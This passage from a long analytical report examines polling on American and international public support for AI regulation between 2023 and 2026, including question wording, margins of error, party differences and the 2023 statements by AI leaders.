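YouGov asks Americans whether each of some 40 industries should be more regulated, less regulated or left as it is. *Regulation of Industries* (2023) has its first results for AI, from a survey of 2,000 adult citizens in February 2023. In that survey, 33% wanted the AI industry "much more" regulated and 25% "somewhat more". ChatGPT had been out for two months by then, so the survey doesn't measure opinion before chatbots.

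YouGov's *Regulation of Industries* (2024) put the figures at 49% and 23% in September 2024. YouGov reports a total rise of 15 points, though the rounded percentages give 14. Public Citizen, which campaigns for strict rules, describes the earlier poll as a year old in its list of polls, *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), but 19 months had passed.

The published margins of error are 2.4 points for 2023 and 2.7 for 2024. In 2024, however, YouGov asked each person about only half of the industries, so about 1,130 people rated AI and the margin for that question was nearer 3.8. The rule for comparing polls then gives:

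margin for the change = √(2.4² + 3.8²) ≈ 4.5

The rise is more than three times as large. But the formula assumes a random sample, and YouGov uses an opt-in panel, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The other industries on the list give a rough idea of how much greater. YouGov (2024) found that opinion on most of them had hardly changed. The exceptions included professional sports, where the share wanting more regulation fell by 11 points, and entertainment, where it fell by 8. People had little obvious reason to change their minds about regulating sports, so swings of that size may be mostly noise. Opinion on AI still moved further than opinion on any other industry, and AI replaced pharmaceuticals at the top of the list. A general shift in favor of regulation can't explain this, because it would have raised the figures for banks and airlines too.

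Nearly all the growth was in the strongest answer, "much more". The share content with the current level of regulation halved, from 16% to 8%, as did the share wanting less, from 10% to 5%. "Not sure" fell only from 16% to 14%. These net figures don't follow individuals, but they suggest that the increase came mainly from people who changed an existing view. They are stronger evidence that people changed their minds than the rise between 2018 and 2023 in agreement that AI needs careful management.

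Support then held steady for about a year. YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025) found that 71% wanted more regulation of AI in August 2025, including 76% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans. Only 512 people in that poll rated AI, so the margin of error is about 6 points and the poll could have missed a modest rise or fall.

Quinnipiac University (2026) has polled people twice on whether the government is doing enough to regulate AI, and the share who said it was not rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Chance could explain that 5-point rise unless each poll had a margin of error below about 3.5 points. "Don't know" answers also fell by 3 points, so some of the new critics may previously have had no opinion. Expectations of AI worsened much more. The share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%, and the share who thought the same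 about education rose from 54% to 64%. Chance would be unlikely to explain increases that large even if each poll had a margin of error of 5 points.

Another weakness of questions about "more" or "enough" regulation is that they measure the gap between what people want and what they think exists. Someone who wanted the same safety tests in both years might have said "enough" in 2025 and "not enough" in 2026 because AI had become more powerful. A strict new law could also lower these figures without changing how strict people think the rules should be.

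### The same people, four months apart

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed the same people twice, which removes much of the error that comes from drawing a new sample each time. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 adult citizens interviewed in February and March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center interviewed 1,241 of them again in June and July.

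In the second round, 68% said "too little". Among people who answered both times, the increase was 3.4 points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 7.1, so the Annenberg Public Policy Center could not rule out that nothing had changed. Over the same four months, opposition to building new data centers nearby rose from 49% to 61%, well outside the margin of error, so the survey could have detected a large shift in opinion on regulation if there had been one.

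In *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the progressive polling project Navigator Research found that 66% of respondents wanted more regulation of AI in October 2026, up from 60% in December 2025, while 12% wanted less. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, the margin of error would be about 3.1 points for each poll and about 4.4 points for the change between them, so the six-point rise would be larger than the margin of error.

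The change in Navigator's figures exceeds its margin of error by less once weighting is included. In the second Annenberg survey, weighting increased the variance by two-thirds, which multiplied the margin of error by about 1.3. If weighting had the same effect on Navigator's polls, each would have a margin of 4.0 points, and the change between them would have a margin of 5.7. Support probably rose during 2026, but Navigator's polling alone is not strong evidence of that. Quinnipiac's and Annenberg's figures also rose, which strengthens the evidence, although both increases were small.

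### Worry rose early and then leveled off

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT came out, 38% were more concerned, about the same as a year earlier. By the first week of August 2023, less than eight months later, the share had risen to 52%. It has since stayed between 50% and 52%, and was 52% in the latest survey, of 3,488 adults in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

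Pew's question doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Someone who was slightly more concerned than excited in 2023 and frightened in 2026 would have given the same answer both times. This may partly explain why Quinnipiac found growing pessimism while Pew's figure stayed level.

Concern stayed steady overall but changed within age groups. It rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026 among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Young adults had been the least worried group in 2022. In the same analysis, 71% of all adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in August 2024. Each survey included several thousand people, so the margin of error for that increase is only about 2.4 points.

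Awareness of AI grew more steadily. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Americans who had heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 47% in June 2025. It was 48% in February 2026, when Pew dropped an introductory sentence from the question.

### Nervousness abroad

The early jump in worry also happened outside the United States. Since 2022 the polling company Ipsos has asked people in about 30 countries whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, agreement rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, then was 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Pew's measure of concern followed almost the same path. Ipsos has changed the list of countries over the years, so some of the difference between years may come from which countries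 were included.

People in these countries also became more hopeful. The share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 52% to 59% in three years, with increases of 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain. Americans seem to have moved the other way on a similar question. Quinnipiac found that the share who expected AI to do more good than harm in daily life fell from 38% to 34% in a year. Worry about AI can apparently grow whether optimism about it is rising or falling.

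Neither Ipsos question is about regulation, so the answers can't show whether support for new laws has grown in Germany or Britain. In 2025, however, 79% across the 30 countries thought companies should have to disclose when they use AI.

The table shows the repeated questions together. All are about American adults except the last.

| Pollster | Question or answer | Dates | Sample | Result | Change in points |
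|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | The AI industry should be "much more" or "somewhat more" regulated | Feb. 2023, Sept. 2024, Aug. 2025 | 2,000; about 1,130; 512 | 58%, 72%, 71% | +14 (YouGov says 15), then −1 |
| Quinnipiac University | The government is not doing enough to regulate the use of AI | Apr. 2025, Mar. 2026 | Adults | 69%, 74% | +5 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | The government has done too little to regulate AI | Feb.–Mar. 2026, June–July 2026 | 1,330; 1,320 | 65%, 68% | +2.5 before rounding |
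| Navigator Research | Want more regulation of AI | Dec. 2025, Oct. 2026 | Adults | 60%, 66% | +6 |
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life | Apr. 2025, Mar. 2026 | Adults | 44%, 55% | +11 |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Dec. 2022, Aug. 2023, June 2026 | 3,488 in 2026 | 38%, 52%, 52% | +14, then 0 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | Dec. 2022, June 2025, Feb. 2026 | 5,119 in 2026 | 26%, 47%, 48% | +21, then +1 |
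| Pew Research Center | AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | Aug. 2024, June 2026 | 5,410; 3,488 | 64%, 71% | +7 |
| Ipsos, in Stanford HAI | AI products and services make me nervous | 2022, 2023, 2025 | 23,216 in 2025 | 39%, 52%, 52% | +13, then 0 |

### Where opinion stood in late 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. The survey has not been repeated, but it shows where opinion stood at the time. It used a probability sample and had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. It found that 64% thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say "too quickly" (76% to 54%),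 but about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

A month later, the University of Southern California asked 2,980 Americans whether the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 76% said it was. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 86% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans held this view. The overall figure is 8 points above Annenberg's summer result for nearly the same question. The gap is not good evidence of a trend, because the two universities used different panels and Quinnipiac had already found 74% in March.

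Other polls put support lower. Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026) reports that in a Vanderbilt University poll that March, 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats favored regulating AI. Republicans are not usually the more favorable party, and the result shows that the party pattern is still unsettled. Stanford HAI describes a 2025 survey covering all 50 states in which 41% feared that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% feared that it would go too far. More than a third were not sure, much as in the 2018 Brookings poll.

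Differences in wording can also create a false trend. Governing (2023) reports a Pew survey from August 2023 in which 67% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating generative AI, meaning programs that produce text or pictures. Bevan (2026), in *To AI or Not To AI?*, gives Pew's 2024 figure as 58%, against 21% who said "too far". The two results can't be compared, because the later question was about AI in general. Treating them as a trend would suggest a 9-point drop in support for regulation while YouGov measured a large rise. Bevan also presents the 58% as a judgment on what the government had done so far, but Pew had asked people what they feared it would do.

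### Awareness after ChatGPT

An experiment would best show what changed opinion, but no comparison group of Americans missed the arrival of ChatGPT. Researchers must rely mainly on timing (whether opinion moved when the supposed cause occurred) and correlation (whether the people most exposed to it hold different opinions).

ChatGPT is the obvious candidate to explain the early rise in concern, though its release had little immediate effect. Concern was stable before the release and much higher eight months later, both in America and in the countries that Ipsos surveys. But Pew's survey two weeks after the release found almost the same level of concern as in 2021. Most Americans had already heard of products like ChatGPT when YouGov measured 58% support for more regulation. Support rose after that, so hearing of the chatbot can't fully explain the increase.

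Greater awareness of AI in general doesn't explain the change very well either. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of people who had heard a lot about AI rose by 7 points and concern rose by 14. Over the next two years, awareness rose by another 14 points, but concern didn't rise at all. If hearing about AI made people worried, concern should have risen more in the second period. The rise in concern may have depended more on what people heard in 2023 than on how much they heard.

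ChatGPT changed what people think of as AI. When Pew asked in February 2026 for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of people named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. In Bingaman and colleagues' March 2020 sample, robots were the most common first thought, at 29%. The two surveys used different wording and coded answers differently, but the contrast is large. People who wanted AI regulated in 2026 were more likely to be thinking of a product they had used than a robot from a film.

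YouGov's results offer little support for the idea that people find it easier to demand rules for something they can picture, as they did with self-driving cars in 2018. The share answering "not sure" fell by only 2 points, and it should have fallen by much more if ChatGPT had mainly helped undecided people to form a view.

### Using AI

Personal use of AI has grown quickly. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT in February 2026, compared with 18% who had ever used it in July 2023. The surveys do not show that greater use has made people more favorable to regulation. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found 73% among daily users, 76% among non-users and 84% among people who used AI less than monthly.

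These are only correlations. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more. Either way, the differences are small. If 16% of adults had gone from not using AI to using it heavily, and had adopted the typical view of heavy users in the Annenberg survey, total support would have fallen by about 1.3 points (16% of 8 points). Growing use may have slightly slowed the growth of support for regulation, but it can't explain a 15-point rise.

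Users' experience with AI seems mostly good. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 30% of adults say chatbots help their productivity, and only 5% say they hurt it. More people expect AI to have a negative effect on society over 20 years (40%) than on their own lives (31%). These results suggest that much of the worry comes from what people hear about AI rather than from using it.

Adults under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet worry about AI has grown most since 2023 among adults under 30. Other fears have apparently outweighed any reassurance young adults get from regular use.

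### Fear for jobs

Fear of losing work is the best candidate among those other fears. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, the largest change on any of its questions about AI's effects. The share of workers at least somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%. Pew found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Public Citizen's list includes a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive research group, in which the share of voters who thought AI would probably hurt the economy rose nine points, to 46%, between December 2025 and February 2026.

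The exact timing is harder to establish. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, with no significant change since September 2025. Much of the increase Quinnipiac measured may therefore have come in the spring and summer of 2025, or the two companies' methods may give different results.

Concern about jobs is unlikely to explain the earlier jump in support for regulation, which YouGov recorded between February 2023 and September 2024. Quinnipiac found 24% of workers concerned about their own jobs in May 2023 and 21% in April 2025, so personal worry did not grow over roughly the same period. Expectations for jobs in general had also been grim for years, and in Monmouth's polls they were no worse in early 2023 than in 2015.

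Fear of job losses better fits the smaller rise in support for regulation since 2025, but even then the two did not move closely together. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting fewer jobs rose by 14 points, while the share dissatisfied with the government's efforts rose by only 5. People worried about their jobs may prefer retraining or unemployment insurance to rules for AI developers.

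Young people are the strongest supporters of regulation in only some polls, which also suggests that job fears are not the main reason for wanting it. Annenberg found that 74% of adults under 30 thought the government had done too little, compared with 70% of those aged 65 and over. But Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found younger generations slightly less dissatisfied than older ones. In a Fox News poll, 69% of voters under 30 considered it urgent to regulate AI, compared with 84% of those 65 and over, most of whom no longer work.

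The party differences are more consistent with the theory. In the Annenberg survey, 50% of employed Democrats worried about their jobs or hours, compared with 32% of employed Republicans, and Democrats were also more likely to want the government to do more. But party could explain both answers. No pollster has followed the same people closely enough to show that those who began to fear for their jobs then began to support regulation.

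### Warnings and accidents

In the spring of 2023, leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. The warnings came in the middle of the eight months in which Pew's measure of concern jumped, and a few months after YouGov's first poll on regulation. Their timing fits the rise in support better than the timing of ChatGPT's release does. But more powerful chatbots came out in the same months, and nobody asked the same poll question often enough to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the chatbots.

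Experiments support part of this explanation. The catastrophe headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's study raised worry, at least briefly, but the warning text in Bingaman and colleagues' experiment did not significantly lower support for AI. But a single paragraph is a weak substitute for months of news coverage. The people who issued the warnings in 2023 were also building the technology, which may have made them more convincing.

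The July break-in at Hugging Face, one of the incidents of 2026, cannot explain the changes in opinion that Quinnipiac, Pew and Annenberg recorded. Quinnipiac's rise came in March, Pew's latest survey on concern ended in June, and Annenberg finished its second survey two days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in.

Polls from the autumn could reflect it, but the evidence is weak. Labow's figure of 64% for "too quickly" in September is almost the same as the 63% that Gottfried and colleagues found in February, though the comparison is rough because 16% of Pew's respondents chose "not sure". Navigator's six-point rise in support for regulation could have come at any time between December and October. The clearest change after July is in Navigator's polls, where the share of people who put AI among the top five issues for the president and Congress rose from 11% in August to 21% in October. Even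 that increase has several possible causes, because an election campaign and new calls from AI leaders for a slowdown came in the same months.

Navigator's question about what worries people doesn't help choose between them. The most common answer, at 44%, was safety and security, but that single item covered cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. People worried about voice-cloning scams would have picked the same answer as those who feared extinction.

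### Distrust of technology companies

Public Citizen attributes the change in opinion to the "recklessness and abuses" of AI companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin report that 71% of Americans do not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when they develop data centers, and they call this distrust a key predictor of wanting regulation. This is a correlation, and the causation may run both ways, since someone who fears AI has a reason to distrust the companies that make it.

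Distrust of technology companies explains why support is high better than why it grew, because that distrust was already widespread in 2023. That September, Vanderbilt University (2023) asked people to choose between two statements about Amazon, Google, Facebook and Microsoft. Three-quarters chose the statement that the companies should not have so much power over AI, with almost no difference between the parties. The question included the claim that the four companies "dominate" AI, which probably encouraged that answer, but Public Citizen also lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves.

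In both August 2024 and 2026, Pew found that 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Democrats had become less confident and Republicans more confident, and the two changes canceled out. Distrust that stayed level can't easily explain the big increase YouGov found, but most of that increase came before Pew's first measurement, so distrust could have grown alongside it.

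Quinnipiac did find a change on a related question. The share who said the people and organizations leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37% in April 2025 to 47% in March 2026. Nearly all of the increase came from people who had previously said they didn't know enough to judge. The share who felt represented was 5% both times.

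## How firm is public support for regulation?

Most Americans want the law to require companies to test powerful AI systems before release, and a majority still want this when pollsters offer a voluntary alternative or present arguments against the requirement. Most also accept slower progress in exchange for safety rules. Support for bans is weaker, because many people who favor a ban would rather have safety rules. People also disagree about who should write and enforce the rules, and very few voters based their choice on AI in the November 2026 elections.

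### National rules and state laws

TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) found that in June 2025, 76% of registered voters preferred a single national policy on AI development to 50 separate state policies. A year later, AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that only 16% of likely voters wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Both polls concern preemption, in which a national law or order overrides state laws. Each result was useful to the poll's sponsor. TechNet is a trade group for technology companies, which find one set of rules easier to follow than 50, and the AI Policy Institute favors binding safety rules.

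TechNet's full questionnaire shows that the 76% in its summary comes from the second time it asked voters the same question. TechNet first asked voters how concerned they were that China could be winning the AI race, and whether a single national standard was important "so that America can set standards for the rest of the world". Then 71% chose a national policy. Nine more questions followed, most of them about problems that separate state laws might cause, and only one gave an argument for letting states lead. When TechNet repeated the original question, 76% chose the national policy. Voters couldn't answer "don't know" either time, though 14% to 22% did on nearby questions that offered that option.

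The AI Policy Institute gave voters more options. Half wanted states to be free to act until Congress passes federal rules, and another 20% wanted states to keep setting their own rules indefinitely. The first group apparently accepts national rules eventually. Together with the 16% who would bar state laws now, they make up 66%, close to TechNet's 71%, so the two polls conflict less than they appear to. Most voters seem willing to let national rules replace state ones, but not to stop the states before Congress has acted. TechNet didn't ask about stopping states before then, or whether the national policy should be strict.

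### Safety rules, a ban or nothing

In the same June 2026 poll, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. The margin of error was 4.2 points.

| First option | Second option | Chose first | Chose second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards | No regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | A ban on more powerful systems | 66% | 21% |
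| A temporary ban | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| Required review of AI systems | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| Standards led by the government | Standards led by companies | 62% | 24% |
| A local data center with safeguards | A local data center without them | 73% | 6% |
| A local data center with safeguards | A ban on the data center | 47% | 38% |

People prefer a ban to no regulation by a wide margin, but they prefer mandatory standards to a ban by a similar margin. Support for banning data centers also depends on the alternative. A ban had 57% support when the alternative was a data center with no special rules for AI, but only 38% when the alternative had safeguards. About a third of the ban's support therefore depended on the lack of safeguards.

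Polls that ask only about a ban or pause are hard to interpret. Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. In the same survey, half of Americans expected companies to build expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. Some who supported a pause may have been objecting to the minimal safeguards, and might have accepted a law requiring testing instead.

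The 78% to 8% result probably overstates support for mandatory standards. The description of the standards mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative placed all responsibility on users. Few opponents of regulation would describe their position that way. They are more likely to say that companies can test their own products, so the questions about voluntary review and company-led standards are fairer. More than 60% still chose the stricter option in both.

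Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports higher support in a June survey of 1,690 adults. In that survey, 89% supported making companies disclose safety test results for their most powerful systems, 89% supported independent review before release, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a system "found to pose a risk". Verasight is a polling company and paid for the survey itself, so a campaigner's interest in the result does not explain these figures.

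The answer choices explain some of these results. People could only support or oppose the disclosure rule, and the two sides add up to 100%. When Verasight asked who should have the final say if the government and a company disagree about safety, 35% said they were not sure. When it asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Many of the 89% therefore like the idea of a safety check but have no settled view of how it should work.

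In the 50-state survey in Stanford HAI's 2026 report, 41% feared too little regulation and 27% feared too much. Among those who took a side, 60% feared too little. The survey question was vaguer than one about whether a company should publish its test results, and harder to answer because people had to predict what the government would do. They could also say they were not sure, as did 38% of people with no more than a high school education and 28% of college graduates.

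A legislator can expect far more agreement on a rule requiring safety tests to be published than on "more regulation", even though such a rule is a form of regulation.

### After hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gives respondents some of the information that an ordinary poll leaves out. They read a briefing on a proposal and judge how convincing they find arguments for and against it before making a recommendation. Experts from both sides review the text beforehand to check that it is accurate and presents the strongest arguments available.

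In July and August 2025, 1,202 adults considered AI programs that help decide matters such as medical care, loans and hiring. The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 77% to 84% found the arguments for regulation convincing, and 59% to 69% found the arguments against it convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. In the end, 79% wanted such programs to pass a government test before use, 78% wanted audits of programs already in use, and 74% wanted companies to tell the government, on request, how they had trained a program.

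Since 59% of respondents found the arguments on one side convincing and 77% found those on the other convincing, at least 36% must have been convinced by both. Support for testing therefore did not come only from people who had never thought about the costs. The rule is also strict. In the program's 2024 survey, 81% favored a proposal under which an AI program that failed the test would not be approved for general use, which is close to licensing.

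The method has weaknesses. The 2024 briefing listed harms that AI had already caused, such as biased decisions and fake videos, before it introduced any proposal. The respondents came from opt-in panels. Few voters will study an AI bill this carefully. The proposals concerned loans and hiring rather than the superintelligent systems that worried Altman and Musk.

Required testing had majority support in every poll cited here that asked about it. The lowest figure was 59%, in the AI Policy Institute's poll, for national-security testing of the most capable models. In Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), 76% of adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and only 12% disagreed. Disclosure has about as much support, but pollsters have less often made people choose between it and another policy.

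Support for a new federal agency varies more. In the Maryland survey of 2024, 74% favored one that would monitor AI, recommend rules and enforce them, compared with 55% in Monmouth's poll a year earlier. The Maryland respondents had read about several problems with AI before answering, so the gap may reflect that information rather than a change in public opinion. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported in October that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" may have reassured people who distrust whichever party is in power.

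### Slower progress

Most Americans say they would accept AI regulation even if it slowed AI down, as opponents often argue it would. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9% wanted faster development even if that means fewer rules. In the same survey, 79% also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries (Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

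Two other polls found similar majorities. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports that 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delays breakthroughs. A December 2025 Fox News poll was a tougher test because it offered staying ahead of countries like China as a reason for rapid progress. Eight in ten voters still favored a careful approach, while two in ten preferred rapid progress.

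The White House had made a similar argument that summer, when its AI Action Plan opposed regulation as an obstacle to American dominance in AI, according to the Program for Public Consultation.

Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, found much weaker support than Gallup. In its October 2025 poll, 54% of adults said more government oversight mattered more than faster progress, 23% chose faster progress, and 23% were unsure. Among people who took a side, 70% chose oversight, compared with 90% who chose rules in Gallup's survey. The wording probably explains the difference. Gallup asked about keeping rules for "safety and data security", while Demand Progress asked about "more government oversight", which reminds people who would be in charge. The sponsor's wishes can't explain it, since Demand Progress would presumably have liked a larger number.

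A survey for Google found more support for AI innovation than for regulation, but its question contrasted scientific progress with the protection of industries, not with safety. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries in September and October 2025. Advancing science through AI innovation was the priority for 58%, and protecting industries through AI regulation was the priority for 41%. The American result was closer, at 53% to 44%, according to Stanford HAI. Someone who wants AI to help find new medicines, and also wants companies to test it for dangers, could easily choose innovation.

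None of these questions specifies how much people would lose. "More slowly" could mean a delay of a month or ten years, and nobody was asked to give up a particular drug or a pay rise. The polls show that most people accept trading some speed for safety in principle, but not how much they would trade.

### Which rules people prefer in seven countries

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) report a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Respondents compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

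Safety mattered most. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43% of pairs, and those pairs can't reveal which aim people prefer. If p is the share who chose safety when the aims differed, then:

0.43 × 50% + 0.57 × p = 56%

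This gives a p of about 60%, which is a clear preference but much weaker than Gallup's 80% to 9%, perhaps because people also had to weigh the other two features.

The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large, and they varied by country. People in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred governments to firms, while Brazilians slightly preferred firms. People in five countries favored international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

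Whether people choose innovation depends heavily on the alternative they are offered. Germans had one of the strongest preferences for safety in this experiment, yet 63% of them chose innovation in Google's survey, where the alternative was regulation to protect industries. Indians had only a modest preference for safety over innovation, but 54% of them chose regulation in Google's survey.

Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so people's choices between them can't show whether they would prefer no regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately whether AI "requires regulation", and in each of the seven countries people agreed on average. That question is prone to acquiescence bias, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey states, which doesn't affect choices between proposals.

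### Who should be in charge?

Americans want AI to be regulated, but few trust their government to do it well. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The average was 54%, and the highest was 81%, in Singapore (Stanford HAI).

Pew Research Center (2025) asked a different question, whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, and found more trust. Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not. Trust ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. People who dislike the politicians in office may respond better to "your country" than to "your government," but the surveys also used different methods.

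Distrust of government doesn't seem to make people reject AI regulation, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and support for regulation. Distrust may affect whom people want to write the rules and run the tests. In the Gallup survey, 97% wanted some rules for AI safety, but only 54% said the government should write rules for companies, and 53% wanted companies to create a shared set. 72% wanted independent experts to run safety tests, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves (Vigers and Lall). People could choose more than one answer. A law that requires companies to hire independent testers would fit these preferences better than one that gives all the testing to a federal agency.

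People trust the government more than AI companies when they have to pick one. In Verasight's survey, 49% said the government should have the final say in a dispute over safety, and 16% said the companies should. Only 9% thought the rules AI companies had proposed for themselves were mainly meant to protect the public, while 43% thought they were mainly meant to benefit the companies.

### Republicans and Democrats

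Democrats usually support AI regulation more than Republicans do, but the gap depends heavily on the question. In the Gallup survey, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would keep safety rules even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The AI Policy Institute found gaps of only two to six points on its main safety questions. But when Quinnipiac asked in April 2025 whether the government was doing enough to regulate AI, 83% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans said it was not.

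The Maryland surveys suggest a reason. Between early 2024 and summer 2025, support for testing AI programs before use rose from 76% to 84% among Republicans and fell from 88% to 81% among Democrats. Support for audits and for disclosure of training information shifted in the same way. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president between the surveys. Republicans may have become more willing to give the government new powers once their own party ran it, and Democrats less willing. The same loyalties would make Democrats quicker to say that Trump's government was doing too little, as they did in Quinnipiac's poll.

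If each survey had about 500 respondents from each party, the margin of error for a change within one party would be about 6 points, so both shifts on testing are only slightly larger than chance would explain. But coincidence is less likely because support for the other two proposals shifted similarly. The shifts also support one explanation for the low Republican support that Monmouth found in 2023, when Biden was president.

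The parties differ more over international coordination. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international agreement would therefore face more partisan opposition than a domestic testing rule.

Neither party has gained a large advantage from the issue. In September 2026, voters trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*), although Democratic voters usually want more regulation than Republican voters do.

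### Does AI decide votes?

AI had little direct effect on how people voted in November 2026. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option" in its post-election poll, with 1% saying it drove their vote (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). The economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI in an AP-NORC survey before the election (EconoTimes, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*, 2026).

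By contrast, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that more than half of voters in its exit polls called AI data centers a major factor in their vote. The results are compatible, because a voter can have many major factors but only one main reason. Asking about data centers also brings them to mind, just as more people chose the economy in 2008 when Pew listed it as an answer.

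Local ballot measures let people vote on data centers without choosing a candidate or party. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centers and rejected 13 that would have helped developers build them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said there was little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed restrictions. Because electricity and water were also at stake, these votes do not necessarily show support for testing AI models.

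In Cygnal's poll, people also placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election. Voters can want action on AI without choosing a candidate because of it, which gives organized groups more influence over the details of regulation. Leading the Future, a political network backed by technology investors and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025, and its affiliates supported candidates from both parties.

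## When did companies and governments accept regulation?

The heads of the main AI companies accepted regulation in principle in 2023, but some of their companies fought bills that would have bound them. The European Union passed binding safety rules for developers of the most capable models in 2024, and California did so in 2025. Congress had passed nothing comparable by early December 2026. The Trump administration opposed AI regulation but was using an unpublished framework to decide when companies could release some new models.

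### The statements of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute released an open letter that went much further than its two letters of 2015. The letter called on every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It also called for a regulator dedicated to AI. Musk, Wozniak, Russell and Bengio signed, but no major laboratory paused.

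Altman did not sign, but in May he told a Senate committee that the most capable systems should need a license. Within a week, he and two OpenAI colleagues also discussed how to govern superintelligence, which they thought companies could achieve within ten years, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI CEO frames regulation for superintelligent AIs* (2023). They suggested an international authority, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear sites, and a possible annual limit on how much the most advanced systems could improve.

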